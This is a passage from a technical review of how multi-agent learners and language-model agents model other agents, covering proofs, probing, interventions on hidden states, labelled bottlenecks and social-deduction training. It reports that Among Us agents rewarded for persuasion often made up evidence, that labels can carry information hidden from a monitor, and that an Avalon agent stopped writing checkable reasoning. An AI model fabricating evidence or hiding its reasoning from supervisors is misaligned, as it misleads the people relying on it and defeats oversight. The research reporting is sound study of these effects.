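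The proposal builds on a proof by D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*. They studied sequences in which each new symbol depends on one of the previous m symbols, which chance picks afresh every time. Position g, counting backwards, has a probability λ_g of being picked, and the network has to estimate these probabilities from a single sequence. If π(x, y) is the probability that y follows when the symbol picked is x, the share of the credit for symbol y_k that belongs to position g is

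γ_k(g) = π(y_{k−g}, y_k) / Σ_h π(y_{k−h}, y_k), with h running over the m positions.

D'Angelo and Flammarion constructed a three-layer transformer that computes these shares in its first layer, averages them over the sequence in its second, and in its third sets

λ̂_g ∝ exp(β × average of γ_k(g)),

where β is a learned constant. This is exactly one step of mirror descent, an optimisation method suited to probabilities, and it approximates the ideal Bayesian estimate to first order. Transformers that they trained from scratch arrived at closely matching attention patterns and predictions.

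The hidden quantity in the proof is which past symbol matters, and *Attention as Natural Gradient* replaces it with the opponent's type. However, the proof covers problems where the hidden quantity is picked afresh at each step, whereas most opponents in this literature keep the same type for a whole episode. This difference changes what can be inferred from the same behaviour. In the inverse-planning example, where the partner kept one goal throughout, two steps towards the onions raised the probability that it wanted them from 0.5 to 0.88. If the partner instead picks a goal afresh before each step, in unknown proportions, the same two steps raise the estimated share of onion goals only to 0.64.

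If the proposal were right, engineers might be able to read a transformer's beliefs about its opponent from its attention weights. But those weights apply to positions in the history, so someone would still have to show that a trained policy represents each opponent type at its own position. The proposal also cannot explain the results with varied partners or the prisoner's dilemma, because those agents were recurrent networks without attention layers.

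### The theorem that general agents contain world models

Researchers have also tried to prove that a capable agent must have a model, however it was trained. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind about models of an agent's environment. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a turns state s into state s′.

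The theorem concerns agents that accept goals as inputs. A simple goal is to reach a certain situation now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, whose length is called its depth, and a goal may also offer a choice between sequences. The agent has to be competent at every goal up to some depth n, which means that it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible policy would. If n is greater than 1, anyone who can query the agent's policy can recover every transition probability with an error of at most

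√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof uses the agent's choices to estimate how its partner behaves. Suppose that whenever the modelling agent leaves an onion on the counter, its partner takes it at the next step with a fixed probability P. The agent is given a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can step left now and then have the partner take the onion at most k times in 50 tries, or step right now and then have the partner take it more than k times. A good agent steps right when k is small and left when k is large. If it switches at about k = 35, P must be about 0.7. With P = 0.7, a depth of 101 and an agent that succeeds only half as often as possible (δ = 0.5), the formula gives an error of at most √(0.42/50), or about 0.09.

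Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. It recovered the probabilities with low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needs no world model.

In the onion example, the recovered probability describes the partner, so the theorem can apply to other agents. If the partner acts only on the current state, with policy π(b | s), it is simply part of the environment:

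P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b).

An agent that satisfies the theorem's premises must then encode the combined effect of the partner and the kitchen. The premises begin to fail with more complicated partners.

| Premise | What it requires | Where another agent breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | The transition probabilities never change | The other agent is still learning |
| Communicating | Every state is reachable from every other | A slow partner never becomes a fast one |
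| Fully observed | The agent sees the whole state | The partner has hidden traits or beliefs |
| Goal-conditioned | The agent can pursue any goal in a large family | The agent was trained on a single reward |
| Competent | It does nearly as well as possible from the start | It needs time to find out who its partner is |

Some of these failures can be fixed. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state, provided that δ is below one half. An engineer could then count the partner's beliefs as part of the hidden state. The environment would still have to be finite, stationary and communicating, which rules out a partner whose learning can't be undone.

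The goals in this version still refer to the true state, so they would include goals such as "get the partner to believe that the pot is empty". It is unsurprising that an agent able to achieve any such goal on request would have to encode how its actions change the partner's beliefs. Most cooking agents only have to deliver soup, which they can observe. Cifuentes points out that when goals refer only to what an agent can observe, the agent may be optimal without knowing the underlying world. How much it would have to know is an open problem.

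The agents that Mon-Williams and colleagues trained fall outside both versions, since they pursued one reward and faced a partner whose speeds they had to discover. The proofs also use the agent's first action to recover its model, and such an agent takes that action before it has seen its partner do anything. So the theorem gives a reason to expect models of others in agents that can pursue many goals involving them, but it doesn't establish whether a particular trained cook has one. Richens and colleagues note that even where the theorem applies, it proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

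### Does one policy settle for an average response?

The main objection to the recipe is that training may stop before the network learns to adapt to its partner. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni and colleagues argue that a fixed policy that works passably with everyone is easy to learn and hard for further training to move away from. In the soup example, such a policy averages 7. To reach 9.7, the network has to both store evidence about the partner and learn to act on it, and neither change increases the reward without the other.

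Their signalling game, in which Bob has to work out Alice's code, shows why the fixed policy can be attractive. Bob scores 1 for a right guess, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to guess. If he doesn't know Alice's code, a guess among four numbers scores 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 on average, so declining is the best fixed response. To do better, he has to risk wrong guesses or wait while he learns the code. Ni and colleagues attribute the single agent's lower scores with large pools of Alices to a fixed policy.

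An agent that adapts to its partner can still score lower than a specialist, so a lower score does not prove that an agent's response is fixed. *ConventionPlay* (2026) trains recurrent policies with populations of partners and notes that they may earn less with a given partner than a policy made for that partner, because they lose some reward while adapting. In the soup example, a specialist would earn 10 and a perfectly adaptive agent 9.7. To tell slow adaptation from none, researchers have to look at behaviour. In the change-of-partner experiment, the policy moved the new partner to its better job, which a policy with a fixed response could not have done. But learning two speeds is much easier than learning an arbitrary code. Four numbers and four buttons allow 24 one-to-one codes, and seeing how Alice signals one number gives only partial information about the others.

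Agents trained with varied teammates sometimes outscore agents trained specifically for the teammate used in the test. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and benchmark for cooperation with unfamiliar teammates, trained such specialists to estimate the best possible score with each test teammate, and some agents trained with varied populations exceeded those estimates. The paper attributes this to skills learned with one teammate carrying over to others, while a specialist had to learn everything from a single teammate that could be hard to learn with.

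*JaxAHT* also compared agents trained on reward alone with two methods that add an explicit model, LIAM and MeLIBA. MeLIBA likewise gives the policy an unlabelled embedding of the teammate, inferred from the interaction so far. *JaxAHT* gave all the methods the same amount of training experience and searched up to 140 settings for each method on each task. In a foraging game, the three performed about equally. In a small version of Hanabi, both explicit methods did markedly worse than reward alone. In Overcooked, MeLIBA did substantially better than the other two, and LIAM beat reward alone on one of the two layouts.

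The paper attributes the difference to the roles in Overcooked, where one cook has to carry onions while the other delivers dishes, so the best response changes sharply with the partner. It suggests that in the other games, the model that forms in a recurrent agent may be good enough, and an auxiliary loss only interferes with learning from reward. The benchmark measured returns but did not examine what the agents remembered, so it can't confirm that such a model had formed. If the explanation is right, though, it poses a problem for relying on emergent models, because adding an explicit model helped most in Overcooked, the game where researchers have the clearest evidence of an emergent one.

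Researchers who find the recipe inadequate disagree about what to change. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) examined agents that adapt from the interaction history in OvercookedV2. Based on its findings, it recommended explicit modules for partner inference and training that rewards agents for seeking information. Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, focused on the training partners instead. They generated the most behaviourally varied population yet obtained in Overcooked, but found that variety mattered less for working with unfamiliar partners than whether the population helped the agent learn an implicit theory of mind. The argument from reward predicts this result, because an agent has no reason to distinguish partners who move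 differently but call for the same response.

Better training partners would not make the emergent model easier to reuse. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) criticises earlier adaptive methods for training a policy without learning a reusable model of what the current partner can do. An agent could share an explicit estimate such as "slow at serving" with another agent, or use it for a different task in the same kitchen. An emergent model is harder to reuse in these ways because it is a pattern in one network's hidden state. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest testing whether an agent adapts faster when it starts a new episode from the hidden state left by an earlier one with the same partner, but they leave that experiment for future work.

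## Testing what a network represents and whether it uses it

Before relying on a pattern in a cook's hidden state, researchers need to know what it represents and whether the cook acts on it. The easiest check is to watch the cook in situations where a simpler habit would lead to the wrong action. Reading the hidden state with a probe takes more work, and changing it during play takes even more. Labelled variables need the same checks.

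### Situations that expose a shortcut

An agent's reward doesn't depend on how it chooses its actions. Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) therefore argue in *Mind the Gap* that deep networks may solve social tasks by shortcuts, simple decision rules that earn the reward without the reasoning researchers intended. Their main example comes from experiments in which a subordinate chimpanzee behaved as if it could tell what food a dominant one could see. In a 2020 version for learning agents, the subordinate agent learned to go for food that the dominant agent wasn't observing and to avoid food that it was. On a fixed grid, the dominant agent's position and orientation relative to the food are enough to determine the right move, so the network may have learned a rule about angles and distances instead of imagining the dominant agent's view, as a person might.

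Aru and colleagues list possible shortcuts for other well-known tasks. Positions and distances may be enough to pass simulated false-belief tests such as ToMnet's. Three agents that have to cover three landmarks may rely on everyone's starting positions. Hanabi players may exploit statistical regularities in the game. Aru and colleagues claim only that the results don't rule out shortcuts, not that any of these agents took one. Harder tasks don't remove the problem, since on this view no task unequivocally requires theory of mind.

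An engineer can still rule out particular shortcuts. Suppose that in 95% of training episodes, a partner near the pot sees the last onion go in and a partner far away misses it. A cook that assumes only nearby partners know about the onion will choose the right job 95% of the time. To test for this shortcut, the engineer can add a shelf that blocks a nearby partner's view, or give a distant partner a clear line of sight, so that distance no longer indicates what the partner knows.

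| Partner's position | Saw the last onion go in | Right job for the modelling agent | Choice of a cook that goes by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near, clear view | Yes | Onion | Onion |
| Near, behind the shelf | No | Plate | Onion |
| Far, view blocked | No | Plate | Plate |
| Far, clear view | Yes | Onion | Plate |

The distance rule fails every time in the second and fourth situations, whatever its average score. A cook that has never encountered a shelf might also fail because the shelf is unfamiliar, so the test needs control episodes in which the shelf is in the room but blocks nobody's view. Language models have a related weakness. Gelpí and colleagues cite evidence that small changes to a theory-of-mind task can drastically lower the models' accuracy.

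A cook that passes in all four situations may have learned to check for obstacles on a line between the partner and the pot. That is hard to call a mistake, because a rule that held in every layout would correctly predict what the partner can see. It would still fail with a partner who had heard about the pot from someone else. Aru and colleagues accept that people also use quick rules, and regard them as one valid way of solving social tasks. An engineer mainly needs to know how widely such a rule holds.

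The order in which children learn to understand other people suggests a graded set of tests. According to Aru and colleagues, children first understand that people want different things, then that people can believe different things, then that someone may not know a fact, then that someone may hold a false belief, and finally that people can hide what they think or feel. In the kitchen, the corresponding tests would use a partner that prefers a different job, one that has a different guess about what is in a closed cupboard, one that has never looked into the pot, one that is wrong about what is in the pot, and one that pretends. An agent that fails the false-belief test may still pass the easier ones, and the engineer then knows roughly what is missing.

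### What a probe can establish

Researchers train a probe on recordings of the trained agent's hidden state and test it on new episodes. The probe can score well even if the agent has no model of its partner, so researchers use different controls to detect other causes of a high score.

| Control | Misleading cause it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Train the same probe on random labels | The probe is flexible enough to fit almost anything |
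| Probe an untrained copy of the network | Random connections already preserve the information |
| Train the same classifier on the raw observations | The classifier works out the answer itself |
| Score only the episodes in which the partner is wrong | The probe reads the state of the pot, not the partner's belief about it |

In the random-label control, researchers give each kind of situation an arbitrary but fixed label. If a probe scores 90% on the true labels and 85% on the arbitrary ones, most of its accuracy comes from its capacity to memorise.

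Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues tested whether MIX's embeddings identify the opponent, using an untrained encoder as a control. They fitted a linear classifier on 1,600 episodes and tested it on 400 others. In Kuhn poker, embeddings from the untrained encoder scored close to chance, so nearly all of the recoverable information came from training. In predator-prey and foraging, the untrained encoder apparently preserved some of the information, so training probably accounts for only part of the classifier's score.

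The raw-observation control matters most when the probed fact is easy to calculate from the observations. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) probed the middle layers of three openly available language models just before each chose a move. One game had two actions and was played repeatedly against an opponent with a fixed but hidden strategy. A linear classifier given only the information in the prompt identified the strategy almost as well as the probe did. This is unsurprising, because the strategy is close to the share of past rounds in which the opponent chose each action. But when the target was the opponent's type, which depends on the history in a more complicated way, the same classifier stayed near chance while the probe did much better. The models had therefore computed something that a linear classifier couldn't get from the prompt.

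Probes for beliefs need the last control for the same reason that labelled beliefs do. If the partner is mistaken in one episode out of ten, a probe can score 90% by decoding only the cook's own knowledge of the pot. Other correlations can mislead in the same way. For instance, the probes that decoded partners' speeds from recurrent cooks may partly have decoded which job the cook had assigned.

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that information is present in the hidden state. The probe has its own weights, and the policy may combine the entries of the hidden state differently. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, m₁, which rises when the partner heads for the onions, and m₂, which rises when the pot is full. If the cook's policy computes its score for fetching a plate as 0 × m₁ + 2 × m₂, a probe can read the partner's destination perfectly from m₁, even though m₁ has no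 effect on the score. Training doesn't necessarily remove such unused information, since keeping it may not reduce reward.

The language models often failed to make good use of the information they had. Sobotka and colleagues calculated that acting optimally on the beliefs their probes decoded would have improved the models' payoffs in about 95% of games.

### Changing the hidden state

Aru and colleagues recommend following a successful probe with an ablation, which means removing the part of the network that seems to hold the information. They reason that if the agent still solves the task, it was probably using a shortcut or didn't need that part. Neither outcome is conclusive. The network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, so that removing one has no effect. Removal may also ruin performance just by putting the network into a state that never occurred in training.

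Changing the content, for example from "onions" to "plates", is a more specific test. An equally large change in a random direction should have much less effect.

Probing a network and then altering its internal state has worked for studying an agent's own plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent trained on Sokoban, a puzzle in which one player pushes boxes onto targets. The researchers used probes to detect, for each square, whether the agent planned to step onto it or push a box off it. In specially designed levels, they altered the agent's internal state along the directions the probes had learned, which made the agent form and carry out worse plans.

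The blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* applied the same approach to a partner's intention, but the intervention failed. Two agents start at the bottom of a small grid, and each has to reach its own goal through one of three corridors without colliding. Neither knows the other's goal. A probe of one agent's internal state predicted the partner's corridor with an F1 score of 0.34 at the start, about chance, and 0.90 by the fifth step. Adding the probe's direction for a corridor to the agent's internal state during play slightly shifted the probabilities of the next action but didn't change the agent's longer-term behaviour. Only the direction for the right-hand corridor had more effect than a random vector, and that effect was only 1.35 times as large.

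The researcher's explanation is that the probe found a direction that predicts the partner's goal but that the policy doesn't use. Another possibility is that the probe is detecting the partner's position, since by the fifth step the partner is visibly well on its way. The policy could be avoiding collisions by reacting to that same position, with no estimate of a goal in either case. A classifier trained on the raw observations would help to settle this. A further confound, noted in the post, is that both agents ran on one shared network, so the apparent knowledge of the partner's intention could be a by-product of their shared weights.

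The researcher also tested a trained Overcooked agent. Adding the direction for "dish" to its internal state lowered the team's score by 20 points, but the reason was unclear. The agent encoded the whole kitchen in 64 numbers that weren't tied to particular squares, so the change didn't specify where the dish was or who was holding it. Changing an agent's internal state can therefore have a large effect on its behavior even when the meaning of the altered numbers is unknown.

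Sobotka and colleagues report a similar weakness in language models. Steering a model's internal state towards a particular belief about the game had only a weak effect on its final choice of action. So far, interventions on emergent models of other agents have been much less successful than interventions on an agent's own plans.

Researchers also have to decide how long to observe the agents after changing a network. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that when several agents interact, changing one action changes the history on which all later decisions depend, so measuring only the immediate change in action probabilities can miss the main consequence. The paper compares single outputs and also reports runs in which the researchers remove a direction from the model's internal activity and let the rest of the game play out. In the kitchen, a change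 to the network that makes the cook take one step towards the plates might prompt the partner to turn back for an onion, and the pair could end up making one more or one fewer soup.

### Editing labelled facts about teammates

Labels make interventions much easier, because the engineer already knows which number to change. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) trained policies that choose actions only from labelled estimates of facts such as each agent's position and orientation and whether it is carrying soup. Most of the tests used a cooking game much like Overcooked.

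After training, Grupen replaced all of each cook's estimates about its teammate with fixed values and measured the team's reward over 100 episodes for each of five random seeds. One kitchen had a full set of ingredients and tools on both sides, so the cooks could work together or separately. Two trained pairs could both do the job there, but only one depended on information about the teammate. In that pair, one cook fetched tomatoes while the other served the soup, and replacing the estimates made the reward collapse. In the other pair, each cook worked on its own side, and replacing the estimates did no harm.

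Grupen then changed one label at a time in the pairs that did coordinate, and only the teammate's orientation mattered. When Grupen trained new policies without an orientation label, they depended mainly on whether the teammate was carrying soup. Reliance on a single signal suggests a brittle convention, and Grupen sees this as one reason such agents often fail with unfamiliar partners.

A fixed value might lower performance just because it is unfamiliar. To check this, Grupen replaced the network's output during play with its average for the direction the teammate faced most often, and also tried versions pointing in each of the other compass directions. Performance fell with both familiar and unfamiliar directions, so an unfamiliar direction doesn't explain the result. But the combination of position and direction could still have been unfamiliar if the estimates placed a teammate at the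 pot but facing away from it.

The same method can show whether an agent contributes. When Grupen replaced a cook's estimates about itself, the reward dropped sharply if both cooks were productive, dropped a little if only one was productive but they shared a workspace, and didn't change if the cook had been standing still.

Interventions can also have side effects that look like cooperation. In a game called Clean Up, agents harvest apples that grow only if someone cleans a river. One agent timed its harvest by the movements of the agent that did the cleaning. Interventions on the harvester's labels removed that information, so it got in the way of another agent and both earned less reward. The shared loss could be mistaken for a sign that the two had been coordinating.

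When the training loss gave the labels a modest weight, Grupen's policies with the bottleneck matched the reward of ordinary policies in every environment tested. When the weight was at least ten times higher, reward fell to zero in all but the simplest kitchen, because learning to predict the labels kept the policies from learning the task.

These are among the clearest demonstrations that trained agents act on information about one another. But every label in the cooking game describes something physical. An agent that relies on which way its teammate faces may be using that as a clue to the teammate's intention, or it may just have learned to react to the direction itself.

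### When a label carries more or less than its meaning

A policy can bypass a set of labels in two ways, both called leakage. The policy may get a fact from elsewhere and ignore the label, or the label may carry information that its name doesn't mention. Measuring a label's accuracy does not detect either problem.

Suppose the partner has missed the last onion, so the cook modelling it should fetch a plate if the pot is full and an onion if it isn't. After training, the cook fetches the plate 90% of the time when the pot is full and 5% when it isn't. If the cook acts on its label "the pot is full", setting that label to false when the pot is full should lower the chance of fetching a plate from 90% to about 5%. A fall to only 88% is 2 points out of a possible 85, though it may be statistically significant over enough episodes. The cook must then be getting information about the pot some other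 way. The image-recognition models with an unpenalised residual behaved like this.

Now suppose the label for a full pot is 0.80 when the partner is on the left and 0.95 when the partner is on the right. Anyone monitoring the cook would read both values as "full", but the policy can learn to use the difference. If an engineer corrects the label to exactly 1, the cook loses this information about its partner's position and plays worse.

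| Change to the label | If the policy uses it as named | If the policy goes round it | If it carries extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse it | Behaviour changes as much as when the fact changes | Little or no change | Behaviour changes, perhaps in unexpected ways |
| Replace it with the true value | Reward stays the same or rises | No change | Reward may fall |

Grupen made the second change in Clean Up, replacing every estimate with the true value at each step. Reward fell very slightly, which suggests that the labels carried a little information beyond their intended meanings, but the policies depended mostly on those meanings. In the cooking game, Grupen also compared the usual policies with ones in which reward could not adjust the labels, and the two performed about equally. Policies that relied heavily on the extra information should have lost more reward.

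### The same labels with and without a bottleneck

Grupen's labels do not include beliefs. Doering and colleagues ran similar tests for beliefs on Structured Machine Theory of Mind, their model of simulated pedestrians. The model predicts where a pedestrian will go but does not act, so the results apply to a component that an agent might contain, not to a reinforcement learning policy.

The model estimates a pedestrian's preferences from ten past walks, and their beliefs by comparing those walks with five recent ones. If someone who used to visit a café regularly has stopped going, they may believe that it is closed. Doering and colleagues compared this model with one that had the same inputs, labels and auxiliary losses, but whose prediction didn't have to pass through the labels. The table gives the percentage of destinations that each model identified when pedestrians had combinations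 of false beliefs that were absent from training.

| Model | Known pedestrians, half the walk | Known, whole walk | New pedestrians, half the walk | New, whole walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 26.3 | 41.3 | 28.3 | 41.5 |
| Labels, no bottleneck | 28.5 | 43.6 | 28.8 | 44.9 |
| Labels and bottleneck | 34.4 | 51.9 | 38.0 | 55.9 |
| Bayesian inverse planner | 34.0 | 94.4 | 39.8 | 94.2 |

When the models saw the whole walk, the bottleneck added 8.3 points for known pedestrians and 11.0 for new ones. By then the pedestrian has arrived, so the input already contains the destination. The inverse planner, which starts with a good model of how pedestrians choose routes, uses this information. The learned models average over all the steps of the walk, which gives the last step less weight. The halfway results are therefore better evidence about forecasting. At that point the bottleneck added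 5.9 and 9.2 points respectively, enough for the model to match the planner.

The advantage looked less secure when Doering and colleagues retrained both models from five random starting points and tested them on the belief patterns used in training. This time the model without a bottleneck identified 25.3% of destinations, and the model with one identified 19.6%. When training included many more false beliefs, both scored about 30%. Doering and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck doesn't guarantee better predictions, and that its distinctive contribution is a set of labels that people can edit.

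Editing the preferences changed the predictions as intended. Halfway through a walk, the researchers replaced a pedestrian's estimated preferences with those typical of another activity, such as getting food instead of attending class. This raised the predicted probability of destinations for the new activity by about 15 percentage points on average, and by 34 points when the replacement was an artificial profile with all the preference on that activity. The effects were nearly as large for new pedestrians.

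Editing the beliefs worked much less well. In the simulator, nobody heads for a place they believe is closed, so changing the belief about the actual destination to "closed" should have cut that destination's probability to zero. It fell by only 1.5 points, or 2.4 for new pedestrians. The main test also treats every walk as independent, although each pedestrian took about 32. When Doering and colleagues averaged the results for each pedestrian first, the 1.5-point drop became borderline (p = 0.052), while the drop for new pedestrians remained significant (p = 0.0006).

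Other tests supported the same conclusion. Shuffling the belief estimates between episodes hardly changed the predictions (Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.002). Retraining the model without the preferences substantially lowered its accuracy, but retraining it without the beliefs did not.

The model may have learned to rely little on its belief estimates, whose F1 score on false beliefs was only 33%. Suppose that when a cook's label reads "the partner thinks the pot is empty", it is right one time in three. A well-trained policy would give that reading little weight, even when an engineer has set the label by hand. Overwriting the label would then barely change what the cook does, even with no leakage. So before attributing an intervention's weak effect to a bypass, an engineer should check how accurate the label is in the cases that matter.

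Training on more false beliefs seems to help. In Doering and colleagues' original training patterns, pedestrians wrongly believed that up to five destinations were closed. Adding patterns with up to 12 such false beliefs raised the F1 score on test walks from 39% to 52%. Shuffling the beliefs then had about six times as much effect, partly because there were more closed entries to shuffle. An engineer building the false-belief kitchen could likewise make partners miss events far more often in training than they would in use.

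In the most demanding test, the researchers checked whether an edited model predicts what a pedestrian with the edited mind would do. They made the same change to the simulated pedestrian, ran the simulator to get a new destination, and compared that destination with the model's prediction halfway through the walk. The two matched in 6% to 22% of cases, depending on the kind of edit and on how common false beliefs were. The simulator's destination was among the model's top five in 33% to 47% of cases, compared with 21% for five destinations picked at random. Edits to preferences in the version with many false beliefs gave the best results. Where false beliefs were rare, marking the original destination as closed didn't reliably lower its probability. A cook with a component like this could display "the partner thinks the pot is empty" on a screen, but a supervisor who corrected the display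 couldn't count on the cook changing its plans.

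## Language-model agents that put beliefs into words

A language model can write "my partner thinks the pot is empty" before it chooses a move, and anyone can check that sentence against what the partner saw. The sentence can affect the move because each piece of text the model generates can depend on all the text before it. But that text also includes the record of the game, so the model can choose a move from the record without using the sentence. A written belief is therefore like a labelled variable in a network where a large amount of unlabelled information can also affect the output.

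Designers can prompt a language model to write down what other agents believe or intend, without further training. They can also train it with a reward for inferring those beliefs correctly, or with a reward only for winning. The last option is the closest equivalent to the emergent approach, although a language model has already learned a great deal about people from its training text.

### Keeping the hypotheses that predict well

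LAIP, the inverse-planning system, used a language model to propose hypotheses about an agent but did not act on them. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent that does. It prompts GPT-4 for a guess about the other player's strategy, such as "always plays rock", and keeps up to five of the best earlier guesses. Before each encounter, GPT-4 predicts the other player's choice under each hypothesis. Afterwards, the program updates each hypothesis's score V:

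V ← V + 0.3 (r − V),

where r is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. A hypothesis that starts at 0 and predicts correctly four times in a row reaches 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76. It has then passed the threshold of 0.7, and the agent plans its moves around it. One wrong prediction cuts the score to 0.23, and it takes three more correct ones to pass the threshold again. Recent predictions count most, which suits opponents that change strategy. But the planner receives only one hypothesis, so it can't weigh the alternatives.

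The table shows average rewards over five episodes in games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent environments.

| Game and other player | Hypothetical Minds | Best other language-model agent | Best reinforcement learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors: always plays rock | 50.5 | 17.9 | 1.2 |
| Rock, paper, scissors: counters the agent's last move | 23.2 | 21.1 | 0.5 |
| Cooking: skilled partner | 628 | 403 | 244 |
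| Cooking: unhelpful partner | 427 | 398 | 62 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: copies the agent's last move | 52.5 | 42.2 | 37.4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: always cooperates | 78.7 | 87.2 | 102.5 |

In the cooking game, the agent's lead was large with a skilled partner and small with an unhelpful one, as one would expect if the benefit comes from coordinating. In the prisoner's dilemma, a reinforcement learner called OPRE scored highest in eight of the ten scenarios. Cross and colleagues explain that fixed strategies can do well there without identifying the opponent, and that OPRE probably gathered resources more efficiently. The comparison with reinforcement learning is also uneven, because GPT-4 received the rules in its prompts, while the learners had to discover them through up to a billion steps of play.

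The ablations on rock-paper-scissors suggest that scoring the hypotheses matters more than writing them. GPT-4 found the right strategy only some of the time by reasoning alone. Versions that scored their hypotheses and kept the theory-of-mind prompts averaged rewards above 10 against every opponent. In the full system, rewards stayed near zero or below while the agent gathered information, then rose sharply around the time a hypothesis passed the threshold. An episode of 1,000 steps cost about $10 and took 45 minutes with a 2023 version of GPT-4.

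### Rewarding correct beliefs in Among Us

Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, made beliefs part of the training reward. They used a version of the game Among Us, in which one impostor hides among several crewmates. Players move between rooms and see only what happens in the room they are in. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or voting out the impostor, who tries to kill them first. When someone reports a body, each player speaks twice and then everyone votes.

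The final result tells a crewmate very little about whether a particular message helped, so the researchers added two training signals. For the first, the program asks every living crewmate between messages whom it would vote for now. The listening loss is

L = −log π(q | τ),

where q is the true impostor and τ is everything that the crewmate has seen and heard. For the second, the program adds up the probabilities that the living crewmates assign to the true impostor, and rewards the speaker by the change in this sum. If three crewmates assign 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 before a message and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 after it, the speaker earns 1.3 − 0.9 = 0.4.

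With both signals, a model with 1.5 billion parameters won about twice as often as with standard reinforcement learning, and more than three times as often as an untrained model over four times its size. Most of the improvement came from the listening loss rather than the speaking reward. When Sarkar and colleagues took a model that could already identify impostors and trained it only to win, it soon lost its beliefs about who they were and went back to voting for everyone with equal probability. The result of a game is a poor measure of a crewmate's vote, since a crewmate can vote correctly and lose or vote wrongly and win.

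The crewmate's answer to the survey question is the same output as its vote, so the listening loss trains the vote directly and the vote always matches the stated belief. This makes the method effective, but the result doesn't show that a crewmate's beliefs would guide its other actions, such as whom to follow into a room.

The speaking reward favours messages that move beliefs towards the truth, whether or not the messages are true. Crewmates learned to accuse the right player and cite evidence, but they often made the evidence up. Sarkar and colleagues think this could be dangerous outside the game.

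When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes found a convention that needed no beliefs. They stayed silent during the discussion and voted out the only player who spoke, who was always the impostor. This convention won nearly every game at first, but would fail against an impostor who knew about it. The researchers prevented it by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed. The fully trained crewmates won 51–56% of games against impostors trained to beat them.

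### Learning from wins or from hidden roles

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) compared similar rewards across more games and models. They first trained one player on wins and losses alone, while fixed language models controlled the others. The results were unstable. In Werewolf, where villagers try to vote out hidden wolves, the average reward peaked at about 0.88, where 1 means winning every game, and then fell to 0.38. In Avalon, where hidden evil players try to sabotage missions, the reward rose from 0.23 to 0.39 but averaged 0.25 over training. Training went best in Secret Hitler, where elections and policies reveal more about each player's side, with an average reward of about 0.61.

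The researchers then rewarded models for naming hidden roles from a partial transcript. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, rose from about 0.55 to 0.78 in Avalon and from 0.46 to 0.65 in Werewolf. In Avalon, it rose by 13 percentage points for the first mission and by 37 for the second, when there were more votes and outcomes to draw on. This suggests that the model learned to use the evidence rather than just guess the most common roles.

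Training on wins alone did work for one role, the Assassin in Avalon. If the evil side fails its missions, the Assassin can still win by naming Merlin, a good player with secret knowledge. Much of the reward therefore depends on a single inference about another player, and the Assassin improved steadily. But its messages became much shorter, and it often just agreed with the others until the final choice. So a model can get better at making inferences about other players without writing anything that a supervisor could check.

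Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of written beliefs without training the models. They prompted models on the good side in Werewolf to keep explicit beliefs about hidden roles, to plan how to influence other players, or to do both. The table shows how often the good side won.

| Model | Neither | Beliefs only | Influence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 32% | 33% | 37% |
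| Qwen2.5-14B | 15% | 16% | 17% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 30% | 12% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 19% | 21% | 21.5% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 14% | 18% | 16% | 19% |

Writing down beliefs helped every model, though sometimes by only a point or two. When Qwen3-4B planned how to influence other players without writing down its beliefs, its win rate fell from 21% to 12%, probably because persuading a group does harm when the speaker suspects the wrong player.

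The last step was to train all the players on one side together, rewarding them for identifying roles and for moving the group's votes as intended. Win rates rose sharply, even though winning was not the main reward.

| Game | Win rate at the start | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Werewolf, six players | About 25% | Nearly 100% |
| Werewolf, nine players | About 10% | 95–100% |
| Avalon | Near 0% | 65–75% |

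The trained nine-player team also won between 72% and 96% of its games against nine different models playing the wolves. The rewards for beliefs may not fully explain these results, because a whole side learned together here, whereas the runs trained on wins alone had one learner among fixed teammates. The team's F1 score for identifying roles was also only 0.52–0.64 in the games against other models, so some of its success may come from voting together in ways its members learned in training. The researchers did not test the trained players with unfamiliar teammates.

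After training, whole games scored 2.52 out of 5, up from 1.43, with evaluators who didn't know which model had played. The paper describes the evaluators as people, but one of its checks implies that a language model supplied some of the ratings.

### Stating a belief and using it

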